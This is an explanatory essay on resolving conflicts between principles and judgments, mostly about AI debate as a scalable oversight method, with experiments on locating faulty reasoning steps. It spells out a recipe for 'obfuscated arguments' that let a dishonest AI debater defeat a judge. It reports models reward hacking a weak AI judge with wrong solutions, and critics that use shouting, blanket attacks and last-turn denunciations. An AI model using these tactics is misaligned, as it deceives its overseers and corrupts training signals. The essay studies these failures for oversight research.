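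It therefore seems reasonable to require a choice from anyone proposing a theory that ranks every possible population, because the theory has to rank A+. Someone who is only judging whether Z is better than A could instead say how much they doubt each step and which consequences they would find hardest to accept. They should also become somewhat less confident, since able people who badly wanted to find the fault have looked for decades without agreeing on one.

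### Letting cases and principles correct each other

Philosophers usually handle such conflicts with a method called reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in the 1950s. People give up a rule of inference if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight 2017) gives the example of someone who thinks lying is always wrong but meets a case where it seems right. They can revise the principle, the judgment about the case, or both.

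Reflective equilibrium gives no kind of judgment fixed priority, unlike the strict locating rule or a rule of always following one's overall impression. It allows Huemer to give up his judgment about Z and Parfit to give up a principle about equality.

In the narrow version of the method, people look for principles that fit their initial judgments, with only small corrections. In the wide version, which Norman Daniels developed and Rawls also preferred, people consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. Daniels added that these background theories need some support of their own. Otherwise, people could adopt a theory because it fits their moral judgments and then cite it as further evidence for those judgments.

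Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied how people without philosophical training handle conflicts in population ethics. In an online experiment, 543 participants chose whether to endorse general principles, then judged particular cases. When their answers conflicted, they could drop the principle, change their judgment of the case, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to drop the principle than to change their judgment. This shows that they were more attached to their judgments of the cases, but it doesn't show that those judgments were right.

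The obvious objection is that the method protects prejudice. People who start with bigoted judgments and adjust their principles to fit may only make their bigotry more consistent. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had shown why believing something strongly at the start should make it more credible. Peter Singer argued that some moral judgments are emotional responses that evolved in conditions that no longer exist.

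The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that this objection applies mostly to the narrow version. In the wide version, people have to consider theories such as Singer's evolutionary account, which may persuade them to give up a judgment they once held firmly. Huemer's account of why Z seems repugnant can have the same effect. Excluding suspect judgments at the start would require a test for identifying them, and people would have to defend that test too.

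This reply depends on people changing their minds, and some evidence suggests that reflection doesn't help them do so as much as it should. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who starts with a completely fixed belief that random killing is a duty could follow the method and still hold that belief. Defenders of the method compare this to a committed creationist who follows scientific procedure and learns nothing.

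Rawls did try to keep out some bad judgments by starting from "considered" ones, made by people who are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. An administrator protecting her budget would fail the last condition. But he also allowed people to discard judgments in which they had little confidence, and this could exclude her unease about the night round even if it came from real experience. The encyclopedia illustrates the danger with someone who has far-right commitments but feels a faint pull toward equality that they can't explain well. Discarding that feeling at the start would remove the judgment most likely to correct the others.

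## AI debate and flaws that neither side can find

The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion has only three premises, and philosophers have had four decades to find the false one. In an AI debate, the honest side may have only a few turns to find one false step among thousands. If it can't, it may lose even though both debaters know the conclusion is false.

### Ten choices and one step to check

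Debate saves the judge's time by following a single path through an argument. Suppose an AI defends a conclusion with 1,024 steps. It divides the steps into halves and claims that every step in each half is correct. Its opponent picks a half to dispute, the first AI divides that half again, and after ten choices only one step is left. The judge reads and checks only that step.

The verdict therefore depends on the opponent's choices. An opponent who knows which step is false can reach it every time, but one who knows only that some step is false has to guess, and reaches it in one debate out of 1,024. In the rest, the judge finds a correct step and sides with the wrong debater. So the honest side relies mainly on knowing where the fault is, and without that knowledge, training would mostly reward the AI that defends the false conclusion.

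Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle problems far too hard for the judge to check directly. Optimal play means that the honest debater always picks the right branch, which can take unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but Barnes and Christiano say they had hoped an AI would understand a problem well enough to choose the right branches anyway.

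### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on getting correct answers from experts whom the questioner can't check. The work continued in 2020 with debates between people over physics puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

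The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. If the teammate's answers didn't match what the debater said later, the opponent could show the judge the mismatch.

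They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can find. Their recipe for building one goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure the claim is substantial enough to support your answer if the judge assumes it, and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
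3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two points in the same way, and keep going.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw ends up. Barnes and Christiano show this with an example in pure logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be claims that each have an even chance of being true, such as the results of three coin tosses that nobody has looked at. "If P, then Q" counts as false only when P is true and Q is false. The debater makes four claims:

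1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together give A. Claims 3 and 4 give "if A, then F", and so F follows. Every inference is valid, so one of the claims must be false, but which one depends on the coins:

| How the coins landed | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | Claim 1 |
| A false, B false | Claim 2 |
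| A true, C true | Claim 3 |
| A true, C false | Claim 4 |

An honest opponent who is certain that F is false also knows that exactly one of the claims is false, but can only guess which. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims. Two rounds gave four claims, and ten would give 1,024, still with only one false.

### RSA-2048 and a complaint that anyone can make

Barnes and Christiano's best-known example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge to anyone who could find its factors. The debaters argue about whether it has any factors at all, apart from 1 and itself. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. The honest debater reports the result of such a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

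1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these steps is false. But someone who could always tell which one to dispute could use that ability to factor the number, which is far beyond the debaters. So the honest debater can say only that one of the steps is wrong, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

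The judge then has two complicated arguments and two identical complaints. Every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If one step in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it.

The researchers admit that RSA-2048 is an easy case. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Failing to find a mistake would then count in favour of the proof, while failing to find a factor would show very little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

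This is a problem for both simple policies on holistic vetoes. If the judge accepts the complaint "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which", a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. If the judge ignores it, a dishonest proponent can win with an obfuscated argument. A record of past vetoes could help a hospital, but it is less useful here because a debater trained to win will make the complaint whenever that helps.

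Barnes and Christiano concluded that such a debate gives people reason to trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it contains many flaws. A reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument at the start, so that the other could quote its unsupported parts. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was supposed to handle longer ones too.

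### A question about the whole round

They did have a remedy for arguments whose claims are all true but misleading together. They added a question to every round about which answer the claims favour. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a hospital gives poor care, citing the facts that its patients die twice as often as patients at the hospital across town and that the difference has grown for three years. Both facts are correct, but the hospital takes the region's worst accident cases.

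The honest debater can dispute the answer to the added question. The next round is then about whether the death rates show poor care, so the debaters can discuss the accident cases.

This turns an objection to the whole argument into an objection to a step. But the critic has to do more to answer the question than to cast a bare veto. A critic who says that the death rates don't show poor care has to defend this in the next round with reasons the judge can follow, not just a vague feeling about the hospital.

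The added question doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because their claims do support the conclusion. In the coin example, the four claims imply F, so an honest debater who disputed that would be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the rules to let debaters give the probability of one claim assuming an earlier claim is true. This helps critics like Mary, who knew that Bob could afford only one of two trips. If she gave each trip a probability of 50%, she would seem to allow a 25% chance that he takes both. Under the new rule, she can say that Bob has a 50% chance of attending conference A, and no chance of attending conference I if he attends A. She has then reported exactly what she knows, but she still hasn't told the judge which of John's claims is false.

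Another reader proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers thought this was the obvious next step, but they worried that the honest side's reasons might be hard to defend, because an expert may only be able to say that, after many physics problems, this approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. That objection is tacit, so it is hard to defend in the new debate for the same reason as in the old one.

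### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocol, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of naming a flaw, prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, is the critic. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
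2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into smaller ones whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller questions.
4. A program draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
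5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and the debate repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that question.
6. At the lowest level, a person's answer replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes grow in every round.

The factoring example shows why obfuscation stops working. Suppose Alice says that a large number is prime. Bob has run a fast test and knows that it isn't, so he gives her answer a probability of 0. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Suppose exactly one does. Bob can't tell which, so he gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. He also says that exactly one of them is false, which is consistent with the probability of 0 he gave her original answer.

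Alice now has to pick a claim and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. If she picks at random and says it is too low, she will be right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She would profit if she knew which range contained the factor, but in the theory Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, so he could have used her method to find it too.

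An honest Alice can still beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose her answer is correct and Bob gives it a 10% chance of being right. If he then rates the answers to the smaller questions truthfully, those ratings imply that she was right, and she gains because they contradict his 10%. If he keeps lying, she pursues the false ratings through smaller and smaller questions until they reach one that a person can answer. The stakes grow so that her final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

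Bob can reject the conclusion without naming a faulty step, but he has to assign his doubt to the steps, even if he spreads it evenly among them. If he gave every step 100% and the conclusion 0%, as the hospital administrator did in effect, Alice would win at once.

### What the guarantee needs and what it costs

A dishonest Bob can also defeat a sound argument by spreading doubt evenly. If a conclusion depends on 50 claims all being true, he can give each claim a 98% probability, say that exactly one is false, and give the conclusion 0%. As in the preface paradox, small doubts about each claim can add up to certainty that one of them is false. Bob's probability for each claim is off by only two percentage points, so Alice can't point to a large error in any of them.

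Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with value ρ if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If the conclusion depends on 50 claims all being true, ρ is 50. Their example of a fairly stable argument is one for a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. If there are 90 studies, 60 support the drug, and 15 of those would have to be wrong to wipe out the majority. That is a quarter of the 60, so ρ is 4.

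The main theorem has two halves, where *d* is the depth of the debate:

- If an honest Alice can answer all the smaller questions and her way of splitting the problem is stable, she expects to gain at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average gain to at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *s* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power.

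So Alice can't do well on average without being right most of the time. The second half doesn't need stability. If a correct argument is too delicate, Alice loses, but that doesn't let a false argument win. Failing in this direction is sensible for safety, though the need for stability excludes many mathematical proofs, where one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. The researchers suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

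Bob needs a lot of computation if Alice splits a question into many parts. Up to a constant, he needs *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η² calls to Alice's own abilities, where *q* is the number of smaller questions in each split and *n* is the length of the original question. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three smaller questions and more than a billion for ten. Instability increases the number of calls further, because η has to be small compared with the reward for honesty and the number of calls grows with the square of 1/η. At a depth of 3, that reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/6,250,000 when ρ is 50.

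The theorem also assumes that people answer the smallest questions correctly and that training finds the right strategies. The proof shows that a good Bob of modest size exists, but not how to find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

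Attempts to train such debaters have gone badly so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small language models with one to eight billion parameters debate questions about long reading passages. Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% in a sample debate even though he could read the passage, and Alice's smaller questions drifted away from the original one. Her strategy hardly changed during training.

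Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. They may be right, but models this small struggle with long passages anyway, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the debaters failed to learn even without them. The experiment therefore shows that the method is hard to get working at this scale, but not whether it would stop obfuscation if it worked.

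### Ramanujan and the cost of finding things

All these protocols assume that someone can break the reasons for a conclusion into pieces that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from working through steps from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, and they think debate suits only the first kind. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts that took years to learn. An argument for a layperson can't use those concepts, so it may be much longer and have a completely different structure. Even the expert may then be unable to find a flaw in it.

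Alex Zhu's forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises the same worry about HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. To oversee an AI as its supporters hope, HCH should know at least as much as the AI does about the question being considered. Zhu asks whether HCH could match an AI that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights.

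One story about Ramanujan involves a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The task is to find *n* and a house *x* such that the house numbers to the left of *x* have the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer would be a continued fraction.

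A reply to the post argues that people exaggerate these flashes of insight. The condition on the houses simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 (here *x* is 204 and *n* is 288), which leads to Pell's equation, a type of equation that mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The reply suggests that an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. It also quotes Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

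This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't show that HCH could do what he did with a reasonable amount of effort. According to another reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, HCH might have to work out how the AI's methods work and why they succeed. The effort this takes could grow much faster than the AI's own, because HCH might first need theories that nobody has developed yet.

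Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning is good enough to check Ramanujan's results, and doubts only that it could have produced them. This is a serious limitation for a locating rule, because a faulty step may be easy to check once someone has pointed it out, but finding it may take the kind of insight that doesn't divide into small questions. The administrator is worse off than Ramanujan in one respect, since other mathematicians could prove his theorems later, whereas her unease about the night round may never lead to anything her colleagues can prove.

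### When people get the small questions wrong

Even a perfect search for the faulty step ends with a person judging that step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each small question correctly, although experts disagree about some of them. They think dividing the work is still useful as long as each small question is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true for the questions that matter most.

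They also think that existing protocols handle correlated evidence badly, because debate usually treats a conclusion as simply following from its parts. Groups of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, suppose three findings each have an even chance of being true, and learning whether one is true doesn't change the odds of any other. If they are fully independent, all three are true one time in eight. But they could also be related so that the three are never all true. Nobody would discover this by checking the findings one at a time, or even in pairs.

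Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem because Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers. This is also why the amount of work he must do grows so quickly with the number of smaller questions. But only one question goes forward to the next round, with a single probability, so a dependence between different branches further down can still go undetected.

People also make mistakes when they carry out checks they understand. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single AI about a claim. Each check that the claim passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough. The person rejects the claim if it fails a check or time runs out. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, this procedure can guarantee that the person rarely accepts one, whatever the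 AI says.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and a tired reviewer wrongly fails a true claim on 3% of checks. With seven checks, a false claim gets through less than 1% of the time and a true claim 81% of the time. With ten checks, the figures are about 0.1% and 74%. Smaller checks can improve this if they are easy enough that the reviewer makes fewer mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues work out how much easier they would have to be.

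The simulations used a second language model in place of the human reviewer, so they don't show how often real reviewers make such mistakes. The guarantee also depends on each check having a decent chance of exposing a false claim. If an obfuscated argument has one false step in 1,024, a random check of a single step has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The reviewer would need thousands of checks, and would almost certainly reject a sound argument of the same length by mistake.

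### Debate with weak judges in 2026

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another's work during training, and the judge is often the weaker model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style maths problems this way. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy rose and then fell.

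In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against each solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model stayed close to its best performance. At its peak, the model got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the small gap between the last two. The lasting accuracy is probably more important, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

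In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that critics pointed out specific mistakes, but also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. When critiques had no length limit, the critic fooled the judge and training collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

The post compares the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the defendant is guilty. Arguing this way is acceptable in training because developers keep only the model's first answer and discard the debate. But a word limit may prevent a critic from explaining subtle flaws, especially those that take longest to put into words.

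*Research update: RL on Debate Games*, from July 2026, describes a similar experiment that was less successful at protecting the judge. The solver's accuracy improved, but critics learned to attack every solution, right or wrong. In longer debates, some critics first agreed that a solution was correct, then denounced it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The experiment was a small set of training runs with one random seed, but it shows what can happen when a critic earns the same reward for inventing a fault as for finding a real one.

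Naming a fault also helps only if the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges who heard a critic with judges who heard only the AI defending its own answer, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. The critic clearly improved verdicts in three pairs. In two of these, the improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and in the third it came mostly from judges recognising more right ones. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

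In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once the critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests checking, before relying on such a system, whether the critic knows more than the judge and whether the judge will test the critic's claims.

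The evidence on longer debates is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that replies after the opening statements made no measurable difference, but Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge during training. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selected the best of many sampled answers instead of training a model, extra rounds also made the judge harder to exploit. Replies may matter mainly when optimization pushes debaters to find the judge's weaknesses.

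Competition maths and programming puzzles have answers that a computer can check, and their solutions are usually short enough for a critic to search. These results are therefore weak evidence about arguments so long that neither side can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also expect the human's role to change, with people designing the rules of debate and auditing the results while AI judges decide the individual debates. An auditor who thought a result looked wrong but couldn't say why would be in the administrator's position again.

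## Experiments on finding the faulty step

A debate ends with a person answering one small question, so the method depends on people judging a step correctly without seeing the rest of the argument. Ought tested whether people can do this in a 2020 film-review experiment, in which one bad step was enough to defeat a claim.

### Strangers who each judged one step

The reviews were by the American critic Roger Ebert. Ought employees read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. They had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. They then built a short argument for the claim, whether or not they believed it. Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step.

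Each judge gave a probability that the step was valid. To turn these probabilities into a verdict, Ought had to decide which judge's answer to use and how high it had to be for the step to pass. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the step fails under a rule that uses the lowest answer and requires at least 50%, but passes under one that uses the highest answer and requires at least 35%.

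Judges who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows how well the procedure did with and without arguments. Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
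|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The 100% in the top row means little, because only two claims passed. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

The results in the other rows are also optimistic, because Ought chose the settings for each row after seeing the data, to pass as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. For the bottom row, Ought used almost the lowest answer for each step and passed the step if that answer was above 23%. With the median answer and a threshold of 75%, precision would have been 60%, recall 25% and accuracy 55%. The researchers say the difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

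Ought checked how often the judges found a clearly bad step. In nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, roughly a quarter or more of the judges gave some step less than a 25% chance of being valid. This happened in only one of the 24 arguments for true claims. So strong doubt about a single step was a good sign that the claim was false, but most arguments for false claims had no step that was doubted this much.

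### Evidence that is missing or spread out

The false claim about the film banned in China passed even though nothing in the argument showed that the reviewer liked the politics. The fault was therefore in the last inference. Some judges were assessing that inference directly, because they were asked to assume that all the subclaims were true and say how likely this made the claim.

They were therefore free to reject it. To make such gaps easier to notice, Ought suggested letting rebuttals contain claims, such as "nothing here shows that the reviewer was pleased about the politics", as well as quotations, but had not yet tested this.

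Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Several other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but they were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation.

The procedure also rejected sound arguments. At one setting, 12 of the 24 true claims failed, and indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of these failures. For example, a paragraph in one film review describes how, before she snaps, Ruth has to put up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver who fills the road with black smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. No single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly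 positive.

Someone who had to point to the sentence containing the praise would fail. The hospital administrator could have the same difficulty with an objection to ending the 2 a.m. round. If her unease comes from a thousand ordinary nights, she won't be able to justify it by pointing to any one of them.

Ought hoped that larger arguments with more layers would capture such nuances. They might, but because one rejected step is enough to reject the claim, larger arguments are also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If judges independently reject 5% of sound steps, a sound argument of four steps passes 81% of the time and one of 20 steps only 36% of the time.

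### Marking the first wrong step

Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation than film reviews. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to check an AI model's solutions to math problems. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. Before starting the main work, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The final dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

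Most of these solutions reached a wrong answer through convincing steps. The labellers knew the right answer, so they usually knew from the start that some step was wrong and only had to find it.

OpenAI used the step labels to train a model that scores solutions, and compared it with one trained only on whether final answers were right. Each model chose one of 100 attempts at every question from recent science and maths exams. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers. The two sets of training data also differed in size and difficulty, but a smaller experiment that controlled for these differences also favoured step labels. Lightman and colleagues think step labels teach more because a model trained only on final answers has to work out where each wrong solution failed.

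This is good evidence that it's worth asking for a location. But Lightman and colleagues also say that, when a solution has no easily checked answer, judging it is equivalent to finding its first mistake. If that were always true, the locating rule would never block a justified rejection, because anyone with grounds to reject a conclusion could also name the faulty step. It is true of a labeller who reads line by line until something fails, but a student who sees that a solution gives a triangle a side of length −3 knows the solution is wrong before reading any of the steps.

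Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to mark the earliest error in AI-written solutions, many of them to competition problems. The experts hesitated so much that the researchers gave them model solutions for comparison. Three experts judged each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

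Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed much more often when the solution was correct:

| Source of the problems | Solution is correct | Solution has an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 96% | 67% |
| MATH | 92% | 59% |
| OlympiadBench | 85% | 53% |
| Omni-MATH | 80% | 48% |

Part of this gap arises because there is only one way to call a solution correct, but a nine-step solution can be faulty in nine places. Still, two experts can both be right to reject a solution even if they name different steps. A hospital that compared their answers might conclude that neither had a real objection.

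Zheng and colleagues also found that 52% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained an error. This favours checking steps, because someone who looked only at the conclusion would have no reason to reject any of these solutions.

The first wrong step also depends on what counts as wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it affects whether the solution is valid. Over a period of training on these labels, the number of errors that the model flagged at an earlier step than the ProcessBench experts rose from 158 to 379. The researchers think the difference in definitions explains most of the gap in scores, though they haven't tested this.

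The translation can also make a correct step look faulty. One step correctly relies on the rule that *x*^*m* − *y*^*m* is always divisible by *x* − *y*, but its Lean version refers to this rule in a form that the program doesn't accept, so the step gets the label "incorrect".

The administrator's hospital would also have to decide what counts as a faulty step. She might object to the claim about alarms because nobody has shown that they catch trouble, or because she believes they don't. Both objections would count as naming a faulty step under one definition, but the first might not under the other.

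Researchers still use ProcessBench to test models. Its score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model that flags every solution scores zero. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall result came from a model trained with a large additional set of step labels, while a model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. Finding errors therefore still seems to depend heavily on training examples in which somebody has already marked them.

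### Noticing a mistake, finding it and explaining it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated finding a mistake from fixing it. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that a Google model wrote for simple tasks. In one, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order. Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but its final answer included the word in the right place.

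People without special training almost always agreed on the first mistake in such solutions. GPT-4, the best AI model at the time, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, only 53% of the time. Correcting the answer was easier for models, which could often do it when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

Asking about every step separately, rather than about the whole solution at once, made models considerably more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none. The researchers suspect that every additional question is another chance for a false alarm. A human overseer who has to approve 50 steps one at a time could run into the same problem.

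Tyen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell that an answer was wrong without finding the exact mistake. They counted any reported mistake as a prediction that the final answer was wrong. On arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo scored 86 out of 100 on this measure, though it found the right step 43% of the time. However, 85% of the answers were wrong, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 78. On several other tasks the models scored below that.

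More recent models are much better at locating errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with models trained to reason at length before answering. The table compares GPT-4 with OpenAI's o3, which was the best of these reasoning models on three of the five tasks but is no longer state of the art.

| Task | GPT-4 | o3 |
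|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 44% | 91% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 62% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 64% |

They then tested whether models notice mistakes in their own work. They took correct reasoning from nine models and interfered with it at one point, for example by adding a wrong calculation, a made-up fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered and still gave the right answer. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", often came before a recovery. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell.

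Paraphrasing changes more than the expressions of doubt, so this doesn't prove that the doubt itself helped. But a remark like "wait" doesn't name a faulty step, and if such remarks start the search that finds the fault, a procedure that ignored them would prevent some of those searches. This supports the suspensive version of the locating rule over the strict one.

Explaining a mistake is a different task from finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI both to say whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw. In one example, a summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and a good critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws.

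The researchers then compared how well the models judged answers with how well they criticised them. They found no clear trend of criticism catching up as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. This unexpressed knowledge is the closest thing in AI research to a tacit objection. A procedure that counted a model's rejection of an answer only when its critique identified a real flaw would discard some of that knowledge.

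Shao and colleagues' grader of mathematical proofs showed the reverse: its criticisms improved while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Either skill can therefore improve without the other, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing both.

The gap may also be small when errors are simple. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI overseers checked recommendations that either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When they rejected a bad recommendation, they named the broken requirement 98% of the time. These errors were much easier to explain than most because the evidence was always on the screen.

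### People who research an AI's answer

When a hospital suspends a policy, someone has to look for the fault, and that person may already believe that the AI adviser is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position by telling participants that an AI model was correct most of the time but not always. The model answered about three in four questions correctly.

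In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model, which was still below the model's own 75%. Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong.

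In 72 conversations, a participant gave the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. Sometimes the model had simply changed its answer. But in 40 of the 72, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. A contradiction is useful because it shows that at least one of the model's statements is false, even though it doesn't locate the error.

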